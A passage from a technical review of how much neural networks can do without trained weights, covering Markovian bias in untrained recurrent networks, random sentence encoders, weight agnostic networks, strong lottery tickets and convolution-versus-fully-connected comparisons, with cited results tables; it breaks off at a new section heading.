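Even before training, a recurrent network sorts sequences by their most recent elements. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, explain this for networks with sigmoid units and small starting weights. With such weights, each update is a contraction, which means that it brings any two states closer together by at least some factor $C<1$:

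1. Take two sequences that end in the same $r$ symbols. Before those symbols, the network can be in any two states, but with $N$ sigmoid units they are at most $\sqrt N$ apart.
2. Each shared symbol applies the same update to both states, which multiplies their distance by at most $C$.
3. After all $r$ symbols, the states are therefore at most $C^r\sqrt N$ apart.

With 16 units and $C=0.5$, two sequences that end in the same ten symbols leave the network in states within 0.004 of each other, whatever came before. The states therefore cluster by recent history. An untrained network behaves much like a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few.

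The Markovian bias comes from both the architecture and the small weights. In a simple recurrent network, the condition that guarantees a contraction also makes the training signal vanish. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén, in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*, also connect contraction to reservoirs, since a contracting update ensures the echo state property.

To measure how much this bias is worth, Tiňo and colleagues ran sequences through untrained networks of 16 units, grouped the resulting states into up to 300 clusters, and counted which symbol tended to follow each cluster. They compared these predictions with those of trained networks and of Markov models that vary the length of their memory. One dataset recorded the fluctuations of a chaotic laser as four symbols. The other consisted of nested strings, like correctly matched round and square brackets. The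 score is the average surprise at the next symbol, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the same as guessing among the four symbols:

| Predictor | Laser | Nested strings |
|---|---|---|
| Best Markov model with variable memory | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Untrained network with counts | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained network | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Best possible | unknown | 0.477 |

On the laser data, where recent history is nearly enough for prediction, training improved the score only slightly. On the nested strings, where a predictor has to remember every open bracket, training closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained network and the best possible score. Tiňo and colleagues recommend using untrained networks and Markov models as baselines, because training may contribute little to a trained network's good score.

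A bias towards recent inputs also has advantages. Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, prove that networks with a fixed contraction factor can generalise from a limited number of examples whatever the distribution of the inputs. General recurrent networks, with unlimited precision, have no such guarantee. Training doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs* (2021) uses a neural tangent kernel analysis to show that gradient descent on linear recurrent networks also favours short contexts.

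### Did a random LSTM beat reservoirs?

Networks with fading memory are bad at counting. Suppose a network reads strings made of some number of a's, then equally many b's, then equally many c's. With $C=0.5$, its state after 50 a's is almost identical to its state after 51, so it can't determine how many b's should follow. In *Training Recurrent Networks by Evolino*, Schmidhuber, Wierstra and colleagues write that they never managed to train an echo state network on this task. Jaeger had also reported that echo state networks couldn't learn the sum of two sine waves, $\sin(0.2x)+\sin(0.311x)$.

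LSTMs solved both tasks. These are the results that Gaier and Ha cite as the success of a "randomly-initialized LSTM" where reservoirs fail, but that description leaves out the main part of the method. Evolino, short for "evolution of systems with linear outputs", searches for good recurrent weights:

1. It creates a population of LSTM memory cells with random weights for each place in the network.
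2. It builds networks by drawing one cell from each population, runs the training sequences through them, and fits each readout by linear regression.
3. It scores each network by its remaining error and credits that score to the network's cells.
4. It copies the best quarter of each population, randomly changes the weights of the copies, and replaces the worst cells with them. The cycle then repeats, typically for 50 generations.

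*Training Recurrent Networks by Evolino* starts with random LSTM weights and then evolves them. It reports no control in which the weights stay random, so it can't show that a random LSTM beats a reservoir. The evolved LSTMs beat reservoirs on counting and sine waves but did worse on Mackey–Glass, where an LSTM with 30 cells had an error of 0.0019, about 30 times the echo state network's error.

In the counting task, the random changes were mostly tiny. The starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and fewer than one change in a thousand would have moved a weight by more than 0.01. Evolution probably worked largely by selecting among random cells, which may explain why later accounts make the networks sound random. But selecting cells by their error on the task is a form of training.

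The counting results also show how much the training method matters when the architecture stays the same. LSTMs trained by gradient descent on strings with up to 40 of each letter handled up to 120 on average. When trained with the version of Evolino tuned to this task, they handled up to 804.

### Random sentence encoders

Sentences allow a more direct test of recurrent structure, because an encoder that ignores word order is a natural control. Alexis Conneau and colleagues found that untrained LSTMs that read a sentence in both directions produce surprisingly useful summaries of it. In 2018 they suggested that such architectures "encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations".

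Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested three random encoders. All of them started from GloVe word vectors, lists of 300 numbers per word that come from earlier training on a large collection of web text. Each encoder turned a sentence into 4,096 numbers, and only a simple classifier on top learned the task:

- **The random projection** multiplies every word vector by the same random matrix, then takes the average or maximum of each number over the sentence. Word order has no effect.
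- **The random LSTM** reads the sentence in both directions and combines its hidden states in the same way.
- **The echo state network** also reads in both directions, but uses a reservoir without gates.

Wieting and Kiela compared these with two trained encoders. InferSent is an LSTM trained on pairs of sentences that people had labelled for whether one follows from the other. SkipThought is a GRU trained for about a month to predict the sentences before and after a given one. The ten tasks included judging sentiment, classifying questions, recognising paraphrases and rating similarity. This table gives the average of the ten scores, along with accuracy on a separate test of whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, where guessing gives 50%:

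| Encoder | Ten-task average | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors combined, no encoder | 79.9 | 50.0% |
| Random projection | 81.8 | 49.8% |
| Random LSTM | 81.8 | 55.2% |
| Echo state network | 82.7 | 62.9% |
| SkipThought, trained | 82.4 | 69.4% |
| InferSent, trained | 84.5 | 57.3% |

Averaged across tasks, InferSent scored 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder for each task, while SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower. This comparison slightly favors the random encoders, because it uses the best of three for each task. The random LSTM alone was 2.8 points behind InferSent and 0.7 behind SkipThought. SkipThought also used older word vectors, and Wieting and Kiela think it might do much better with good ones.

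The random projection and the random LSTM tied, which weakens the case for a good built-in prior. The random projection ignores word order, so it should have done clearly worse if recurrence explained the LSTM's high scores. Both gained about two points over the plain word vectors, and their larger number of features is enough to explain that. Gates gave no visible advantage either. The echo state network has no gates and did slightly better, though Wieting and Kiela also tuned more of its settings.

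The trained word vectors already contained most of the useful information. When Wieting and Kiela replaced them with random ones, the best scores fell by an average of 5.4 points, about three times InferSent's lead over the random encoders. With random word vectors, combining vectors of 4,096 numbers directly worked better than passing shorter ones through a random projection or a random LSTM.

Conneau and colleagues' suggestion holds in a narrower sense. The random recurrent encoders retained some information about word order, and the echo state network was better than InferSent at detecting swapped words. On a test of detecting whether two clauses had been reversed, the random LSTM scored 63.1% and the random projection 54.1%. The architecture thus provides information about word order that the ten main tasks hardly require.

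How the weights were drawn mattered more for the LSTM than for the projection. With weights from a standard normal distribution, which are much larger than usual, the random LSTM's average dropped from 81.8 to 69.4, while the random projection stayed at 81.5. Large weights probably push most gates almost fully open or shut. Since the LSTM's prior disappears when the weights are too large, it must depend on their scale as well as on the architecture.

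Evaluation details can also affect scores more than the choice of encoder does. Some earlier software padded short sentences with zeros to match the longest one in their batch, then included those zeros when taking maxima. On a set of product reviews, this affected 59% of the sentences, and 82% of the affected ones belonged to the same class. The random LSTM scored 84.0% when the maxima included the zeros and 78.7% when they didn't.

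### Reading grammar from an untrained LSTM

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, left the word vectors random too. They fed the hidden states of a bidirectional LSTM to a classifier with one hidden layer, which had to label each word's part of speech or its "supertag", a much finer description of its role in the sentence. There are 45 parts of speech and 1,327 supertags. They then reduced the number of labelled sentences available to the classifier:

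| Task and share of labelled data | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

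With all the data, the untrained LSTM comes within about three points of the trained one at tagging parts of speech. With 1% of the data, the untrained LSTM does worse than ignoring context and giving each word its most common tag, while the trained one loses only about two points.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the untrained network was only recording nearby words, and that the classifier was memorising which combinations of words go with which tags. To check, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a single hidden state. Untrained LSTMs did better at this than every trained one. Their first layer was best for immediate neighbours, while the second was often better for more distant words. Training replaces some of this record with features that let a classifier learn grammar from few examples.

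This fits the recency bias, since Zhang and Bowman set all bias terms to zero and drew small random weights, which gives an LSTM a very short memory.

One comparison does favour architecture. With all the labelled data, the untrained bidirectional LSTM scored 85.4% on supertags, slightly above the 84.9% of a language model that had trained on 63 million sentences but read only from left to right. Access to the words on the right helped more than the training did. With 10% of the labels, the trained model did better, scoring 82.3% against 77.0%.

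Untrained speech networks can look informative in the same way. *Analyzing analytical methods* (Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi, 2020) studies a network with four GRU layers that matches pictures to spoken captions. A classifier given the network's activity at a single moment could identify the current speech sound almost as well when the network was untrained as when it was trained. The trained network gave clearly better results when the classifier used activity combined over the whole utterance to identify which sounds occurred in it.

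## Searching for wiring instead of training weights

People designed convolutional networks and LSTMs to be easy to train, so the modest scores of untrained ones don't show how much wiring alone could achieve. Gaier and Ha had a program search for wiring that performs a task with almost any weight on its connections. They took the idea from animals born with abilities, such as ducks, which can swim and feed themselves shortly after hatching.

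### Weight agnostic networks

Even a small network has too many possible weight settings to sample. Gaier and Ha therefore give every connection the same weight, which leaves one number to vary. Their search works as follows:

1. Create a population of minimal networks that have no hidden units and only some of the possible connections between inputs and outputs.
2. Run each network on the task with the shared weight set to −2, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2 in turn.
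3. Rank the networks. In 80% of cases, the ranking uses the average reward over the six weights and the number of connections, where fewer is better. In the other 20%, it uses the average reward and the reward at the best weight, so that a network can survive while it grows.
4. Copy high-ranking networks with random changes. A change adds a connection, inserts a unit into an existing connection, or gives a unit a different activation function, such as a sine, a step or a bell curve.
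5. Return to step 2.

They tried this on three simulated control tasks: swinging a pole upright from a moving cart, walking on two legs over rough ground, and driving a car around a track. The table gives average rewards for the evolved networks and for ordinary hand-designed ones:

| Task and network | Separate random weights | Random shared weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
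| Swing-up, evolved | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
| Swing-up, ordinary | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walking, evolved | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walking, ordinary | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Driving, evolved | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Driving, ordinary | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

The swing-up rows illustrate Gaier and Ha's distinction between wiring that is easy to train and wiring that holds the solution. With a random shared weight, the evolved network scores 515 and the ordinary network only 7, though the ordinary network reaches 918 after training. The random-filter experiments suggest that convolutional networks are closer to the ordinary network in this respect.

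The evolved swing-up network is small enough to understand. One group of units pushes the cart back whenever it leaves the centre of the track. Another unit, with a bell-shaped activation, pushes hardest when the pole is still. These two forces oppose each other and swing the pole up. Because the behaviour depends on the balance between them, it persists across a wide range of shared weights.

A weight agnostic network's swing-up score falls from 515 to 57 when each connection gets its own random weight instead of a shared one. Gaier and Ha explain that the weights need to be consistent, especially in sign, but their size is not critical. They had first tried to evolve networks with separate random weights. This seemed to work at one point, until they found a bug that had given every connection the same random value. "Weight agnostic" therefore means that the network tolerates changes in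 the single value its connections share. Giving all connections the same weight is itself a strong constraint, an extreme form of weight sharing.

A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) noticed that some networks did well only with large weights of one sign, and asked whether a single fixed value would be enough. Gaier and Ha report that fixing the weight at 0.7 made the search faster and the result better, but the network failed completely at 0.6. Testing six values makes the wiring robust, and some networks performed best at weights outside the tested set.

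Training the weights still gave the best result on every task. In the driving task, a pretrained image encoder reduced each frame to 16 numbers for the evolved network, so the result applies to steering, not vision. *NeuronSoup* (2026) has a similar limit. It evolves wiring for digit recognition without backpropagation, but its inputs are features from ResNet-18, a convolutional network.

On MNIST, Gaier and Ha evolved a network with 1,849 connections, using digits they had straightened and shrunk to 16×16 pixels. The network reaches its often-quoted accuracy of about 92% only with the best shared weight, chosen on the training set. With a random shared weight, it averaged 82.0%, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points. Training each connection's weight separately raised accuracy to 94.2%, while a two-layer convolutional network reaches 99.3%. Gaier and Ha write that it would be "almost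 embarrassing" if their networks matched convolutional ones, which people had refined for decades.

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the method suits only very small problems. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) credits the method with showing that topology alone can encode useful inductive biases. That is a fair summary, and it is a weaker claim than reading (c), which is that trained weights add little.

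### Selecting connections in a random network

A search can also start from a large random network and remove connections. This approach grew out of the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2018. They trained a network, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. The smaller network could then match the full one's accuracy.

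In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues skipped the second round of training and applied the mask, the list of which connections to keep, directly to the random starting weights. This gave nearly 40% accuracy on MNIST, where guessing gives 10%. Accuracy rose to about 80% when the mask favoured connections whose weights were large after training and had kept their original sign.

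They then trained masks directly. Each connection had a trainable number $m$, and $\sigma(m)$ was the probability of keeping that connection. With an adjustment for the number of deleted connections, a fully connected network reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 97.7% with trained weights. A network with six convolutional layers reached 76.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.3% with trained weights.

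Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, replaced the probabilities with a deterministic rule called edge-popup. Every connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$ has a fixed random weight $w_{uv}$ and a trainable score $s_{uv}$. The network uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 30%. After each batch, all scores change by

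$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,w_{uv}\,Z_u$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of unit $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to unit $v$, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the weight is −0.5 and the output of $u$ is 2, so the connection would add −1 to the input of $v$. If $\partial L/\partial I_v$ is 0.3, a lower input would reduce the loss, and the score rises by $0.3\alpha$. Connections outside the current selection get the same update, so they can return if their scores rise far enough.

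These are the results on ImageNet:

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, selected from Gaussian weights | 20.6 million | 68.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50, selected from weights of equal size and random sign | 20.6 million | 73.3% |

The selected network has slightly fewer weights than a trained ResNet-34 and matches its accuracy, though this result depends on how the researchers drew the random weights. It is almost five percentage points less accurate than the same Wide ResNet-50 with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, where networks can be large relative to the task, selecting connections from a wide enough random network worked as well as training that network's weights.

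These masks are very different from Gaier and Ha's wiring. Ramanujan and colleagues stress that each mask fits one particular set of random weights. A mask therefore doesn't work as a design by itself, because it selects connections together with their values.

*Slot Machines* (Aladago and Torresani, 2021) tests whether the wiring matters here. It kept every connection and gave each one a short list of fixed random values. Scores again determined which value was used, with nearly the same update rule. With two values per connection, a network with six convolutional layers reached 85.1% on CIFAR-10. With eight values, it outperformed the same network trained in the usual way. Since the wiring never changed, the success must come from selecting good weight values. Edge-popup can also be seen as selecting weight values, with each connection set to either a random value or zero.

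### Why large random networks contain good subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork about as accurate as a trained network, which became known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved it for fully connected networks whose units compute $\max(0,x)$. Their proof approximates each weight of the target network with a single random weight, which requires a very wide random network. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, needed far fewer random weights because they approximated each target weight with a sum of several random ones.

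Suppose the target weight is 0.31 and the available random numbers are 0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.81 and 0.47. The closest single number, 0.18, misses by 0.13, but −0.35 + 0.18 + 0.47 = 0.30, which misses by 0.01. Five numbers have 32 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so the error of the best subset shrinks very quickly as numbers are added. The number of random values needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of any target weight grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when they can be summed, compared with $1/\varepsilon$ when only a single value can be used.

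The proof turns this into a statement about networks:

1. Replace a target connection of weight $w$ with many paths through hidden units. Path $i$ multiplies the input by a random weight $a_i$ and then by another, $b_i$.
2. Keep the paths whose products $a_ib_i$ add up to roughly $w$. Since these units output zero for negative inputs, one group of paths handles positive inputs and another handles negative ones.
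3. Do the same for every connection and every layer, using the same first-stage weights for several target units.

A target with $l$ layers of width $d$ then needs a random network with $2l$ layers and a width of order

$$d\,\log\frac{d\,l}{\min(\varepsilon,\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error and $\delta$ the probability of failure. Pensia and colleagues also rebuilt a real network that had been trained to 97.19% accuracy on MNIST. They approximated its 397,000 weights with about 3.7 million random numbers and lost no accuracy. The calculation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, and it required the trained weights as a target.

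*Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets* (Burkholz, 2022) later extended the result to convolutional and residual layers with almost any activation function. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Giroire and Mallmann-Trenn, 2024) added guarantees on how few connections the subnetwork needs. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) proved the result for attention and for transformers without normalization layers.

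This breadth weakens the result as evidence for any particular architecture. Fully connected networks also contain good subnetworks, so their existence doesn't depend on convolution. The theorem also applies to every target of a given size, including bad ones. If a random network contains a subnetwork that distinguishes cats from dogs, it also contains one that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat, because swapping two outputs doesn't change the size of the target. Only the choice of mask determines which of the two is selected.

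Removing whole units is much less powerful than removing connections. Malach and colleagues prove that, in networks with one hidden layer, removing units is equivalent to training a linear readout on random features.

### Finding a good subnetwork

The proofs don't provide a practical way to find the right mask. Malach and colleagues show that finding the best mask is computationally hard in general. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) treats the existence of good masks as settled and finding them as the main difficulty. One cause it identifies is that edge-popup requires the user to decide in advance what share of connections to keep in each layer.

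Their method adds a second set of scores to each layer, for imaginary connections with weight zero, and keeps the top half of the combined list. The real connections can fill anywhere from none to all of those places, so the share that survives is learned. They tested it on Fashion-MNIST with 5,000 training images and a fully connected network:

| How the mask was chosen | Connections removed | Accuracy |
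|---|---|---|
| At random | 90% | 8.9% |
| Edge-popup | 90% | 77.7% |
| Edge-popup | 95% | 60.6% |
| Double-scoring | 81.3% | 82.7% |
| Double-scoring | 90% | 78.0% |

With 90% of the connections removed, the two methods are practically equal. In this table, double-scoring helps mostly by avoiding a bad choice of how many connections to keep. The random mask is a more informative comparison for judging the role of structure, because it removes just as many connections and performs no better than guessing.

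Researchers are still trying other search methods. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) uses evolution, and *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) trains a gate for each connection. Frankle and Carbin's original tickets still need weight training, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that nobody has found a practical way to identify them in advance.

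### Is the search just training?

The weights in edge-popup are untrained only in the sense that their values don't change. Like ordinary training, edge-popup uses labelled data, a loss function, backpropagation and one trainable number per connection. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to $\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}Z_u$, and edge-popup changes each connection's score in proportion to the same quantity times $w_{uv}$.

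Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about pruning, in a section titled "masking is training". Pruning tends to delete weights that were moving towards zero anyway, so the mask moves them in the direction training would have. In one experiment, they set pruned weights to zero only if training had reduced them, and left the other pruned weights at their starting values. The networks did as well as with ordinary pruning, or better when heavily pruned.

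In *Disentangling Neural Architectures and Weights*, Colombo and Gao (2020) use networks in which each connection is either present, with weight 1, or absent. On small tasks with digits and scientific abstracts, these networks often beat ones with individually trained weights. Colombo and Gao think this may be because their networks overfit less. They find the wiring by giving each connection a real number $w$ and adjusting it by gradient descent on labelled examples. The steep function $\sigma(50w)$ turns each $w$ into a value that is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the resulting wiring is a set of trained weights rounded to 0 or 1.

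One can estimate how much information a mask could hold. If a network has $N$ connections and keeps a fraction $p$ of them, the mask contains at most about

$$N\,H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For the Wide ResNet-50, $N$ is 69 million and $p$ is 0.3, so $H(p)$ is 0.881 and the mask holds up to 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes. That is 2.8 bits for every weight of the trained ResNet-34 that it matches. The next table compares similar estimates with the information in the training labels, which is the number of examples times $\log_2$ of the number of classes:

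| Result of the search | Accuracy | Bits in the result, at most | Bits in the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaier and Ha's MNIST wiring | 91.9% | 47,000 | 199,000 |
| Zhou and colleagues' MNIST mask | 97.8% | 266,000 | 199,000 |
| Aladago and Torresani's MNIST network, 8 values | 98.2% | 799,000 | 199,000 |
| Ramanujan and colleagues' ImageNet mask | 73.3% | 61 million | 12.8 million |

The first row counts the bits needed to name both ends of each connection and the activation function of each unit. All the figures are upper limits, because many different masks probably work about equally well, so much of a mask may be arbitrary. But the three selection methods can clearly hold a great deal of learned information. *LotteryCodec* (2025) makes practical use of this capacity by searching inside a random network for a compact representation of an image.

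Pensia and colleagues' lower bound supports the same point. A random network with $N$ connections has at most $2^N$ masks, so to approximate every linear function with $d^2$ weights of limited size to within $\varepsilon$, it needs at least on the order of $d^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ connections. That is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the target weights. The mask therefore has to contain the information that training would otherwise put into the weights.

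The objection is weaker against Gaier and Ha. Their wiring holds less information than the masks, and it works over a range of weights, so it can't simply be a record of particular weight values. But their search processed far more examples, counting repeats, than ordinary training does. For MNIST, it scored 960 networks in each of 4,096 generations, using 1,000 labelled digits per evaluation. That makes at least 3.9 billion digit presentations, compared with 3 million in Zhou and colleagues' ordinary MNIST training.

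All of these networks were fitted to examples of their task, so they are untrained only in the narrow sense that their individual weights were not adjusted. The experiments therefore support the claim that a network can work without finely adjusted weights, but not the claim that it can work without learning.

### Innate wiring

Gaier and Ha quote the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who writes that "much of animal behavior is innate, and does not arise from learning". The search may have happened through evolution, over many generations, so that an individual animal starts life with wiring that already works. On this view, the objection holds for the species but not for the individual. For example, a newly hatched turkey that recognises a predator by sight hasn't learned to do so.

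This is a good argument against the view that a brain or a network must start as a blank slate, but a weaker one for wiring over weights, because animals could also inherit the strengths of their connections. A NeurIPS reviewer made the related point that real synapses differ in strength, while the connections in Gaier and Ha's networks don't. *TRON* (2026) starts from biological wiring and places random weights only on biologically valid connections. But its search then mutates both the weights and the wiring, so a good final score wouldn't show how much the wiring contributed.

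The size of the genome also limits what evolution can specify. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can hold at most six billion bits. Gaier and Ha put the number of connections in the human brain at 150 trillion, or 25,000 for every bit. The genome therefore can't store a separate decision for each connection, as a mask does. It would need rules that each create many connections, such as the repeated filter of a convolutional layer.

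## Trained image models compared: convolution, attention, data and training method

A convolutional network has repeated filters built in before training. Comparisons of trained networks measure how much this helps when training can adjust every weight in all the networks. They test reading (b), that under equal training the structure determines how much data and computation a network needs.

A fair comparison of architectures would give each network the same examples, amount of computation, number of weights and effort in tuning settings such as the learning rate. Convolutional and fully connected networks can't meet all four conditions at once, because a convolutional layer reuses its weights across the image. On a 32×32 image, it uses each weight at 1,024 positions, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once. The convolutional layer therefore does about a thousand times more computation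 than a fully connected layer with the same number of weights, or has about a thousandth of the weights if the two do equal computation.

Researchers therefore have to choose which conditions to equalise. Tuning is the easiest to neglect, because people may have spent years refining how one design is trained and only a few weeks on its rival.

### Five networks and 480 digits

In 1989 Yann LeCun trained five networks on the same 320 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 160 others. The images were 16×16 pixels, and some were copies of scanned digits that he had randomly shifted sideways.

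| Network | Connections | Separate weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two hidden layers, locally connected | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Two local layers, weight sharing in one | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Two local layers, weight sharing in both | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

All five networks classified every training digit correctly, so their results differ only in how well they generalise. The last network has a third as many weights as the fully connected one with a hidden layer and makes about an eighth as many errors. This fits LeCun and colleagues' argument that fewer free parameters make correct generalisation more likely.

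Most of the gain came from weight sharing. Locality alone added 1.5 points, or two or three test digits. However, the comparisons do not fully isolate either effect. The locally connected network also has an extra hidden layer, and the networks with weight sharing have more channels. The random sideways shifts in the data suit weight sharing particularly well. The best design also took many person-years of experimentation, so the networks were far from equally tuned.

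Around the same time, another team that trained networks on hand-printed characters reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The layout of their networks and the number of connections had surprisingly little effect on generalisation, and the team suspected that a large, representative training sample mattered most. Both findings can be right if built-in constraints help most when examples are scarce.

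### Locality and weight sharing on photographs

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, took the steps one at a time on larger datasets. He built a deep network with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single convolutional layer, each followed by two fully connected layers. He then removed weight sharing to get a locally connected version of each, and removed locality to get a fully connected one. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

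| Network | Weights | After 400 passes | After 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 million | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 million | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 million | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 million | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Shallow, locally connected | 147 million | 81.5% | 85.9% |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 million | 72.8% | 78.6% |

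After 4,000 training passes, locality adds 22 points in the deep network and 7 in the shallow one. Weight sharing adds about 4 more points in the deep network and 1 in the shallow one. The fully connected networks score lowest although they have the most weights, so a lack of capacity can't explain their lower scores.

This reverses the order in LeCun's experiment, and the amount of data probably explains much of the difference. With the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a locally connected network has far more opportunities to learn each pattern separately at every position than it does with LeCun's 320 digits. The results on CIFAR-100 fit this explanation. CIFAR-100 has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so there are fewer examples of each class, and the deep network gains 6.6 points from weight sharing. The shallow network is a weak test of weight sharing because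 most of its weights are in the fully connected layers at the top, and sharing removes only 9 million of its 147 million weights.

Depth also interacts with structure, and much of the benefit people credit to depth depends on having the right connections. Among the convolutional networks, the deep one does better than the shallow one with about a hundredth of the weights. Without weight sharing, the deep and shallow networks are practically tied. Without locality, the deep network is 15 points worse than the shallow one.

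### Finding local connections by training

Neyshabur next asked whether a fully connected network could discover locality from the pictures. He started from a standard technique called LASSO, which adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L(w) + \lambda\sum_i |w_i|$$

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, regardless of the weight's size. A weight stays nonzero only if fitting the data keeps pushing it away from zero. Neyshabur's variant, β-LASSO, sets small weights to zero more aggressively.

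It raised the shallow fully connected network from 78.6% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10, less than a point below the locally connected version. Each unit's surviving connections were concentrated in a small neighbourhood of the image, but they were sparser than in a hand-designed filter, so they covered a wider area with fewer weights. The network must have learned from the training data which pixels are neighbours.

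The method recovers locality but not weight sharing, and its accuracy is still 4.6 points below that of the deep convolutional network. Training also starts from 256 million weights, yet a convolutional network with only 1.45 million weights is more accurate.

Neyshabur motivated the method with a theorem about description length. Suppose it takes $|d(h)|$ bits to write down a trained network $h$, in a code chosen before seeing the data. With probability $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples, its true error exceeds its training error by at most

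$$\sqrt{\frac{|d(h)| + \log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

A network with fewer nonzero weights has a shorter description and thus a better guarantee, but for real networks the guarantee is too loose to be useful. At 16 bits per weight, the deep convolutional network takes 23.2 million bits, and with 50,000 examples the formula allows an excess error of 15, although an error rate can't exceed 1. A network would need to have no more than about 1,560 weights to guarantee an excess below 0.5. Neyshabur therefore uses description length as a guide to good architectures. In his experiments, the designs that needed the fewest weights to fit the training data also generalised best when he enlarged all of them to about a billion weights.

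In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt found that fully connected networks learned local filters only when the training images had sharp local features, such as edges. They trained the networks to tell apart two classes of artificial images whose statistics were the same at every position. Different units developed local filters at different positions, and together these resembled the repeated filter of a convolutional network trained on the same task. When the images were Gaussian, with the same correlations between pairs of pixels, the filters stayed spread out over the whole image.

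In these experiments, data and training produce structure that designers usually build in. This supports the view that learning is essential, but it also explains why the convolutional design works so well, since it starts with structure close to what training on natural images tends to produce.

### Convolution as a starting point

A fully connected layer can reproduce any convolutional one with most of its weights set to zero. d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions*, used this to remove the convolutional constraints partway through training:

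1. They trained a small convolutional network with three layers on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes. It reached about 72%.
2. They saved copies of it along the way, including one from before training began.
3. They rewrote each copy as a fully connected network that computed exactly the same function.
4. They trained each of these for another 100 passes with every weight free to change, including the zeros.

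An ordinary fully connected network of the same size, trained from standard random weights, reached 55% to 57.5% accuracy. The copy made from the untrained convolutional network reached 62.5%. The copy that had trained for about 20 passes under the constraints was slightly more accurate than the convolutional network.

The networks also stayed close to convolutional form after the constraints were removed. d'Ascoli and colleagues measured the size of the weights outside the original local windows relative to the size of all weights. This ratio was about 97% in an ordinary fully connected network, because most connections lie outside any one window, but it never exceeded 8% in the converted networks. The new long-range weights were useless on their own but improved accuracy when combined with the local ones.

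The converted networks have the same architecture as the ordinary one, so they can compute the same functions. Their accuracy differs by more than 15 points because they start from different weights. The convolutional constraint therefore helps mainly by directing training towards good solutions early on, and a designer can get part of this benefit from the starting weights alone.

The size of that part is uncertain. The untrained copy has fewer nonzero weights than an ordinary random start, and has them in different positions. A control with the same number of nonzero weights in scrambled positions would separate the two effects. d'Ascoli and colleagues also note that it is unclear which learning rate makes the comparison fair, since the networks differ so much in size. The 72% score is low for CIFAR-10, and they trained without data augmentation.

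### How far fully connected networks can go

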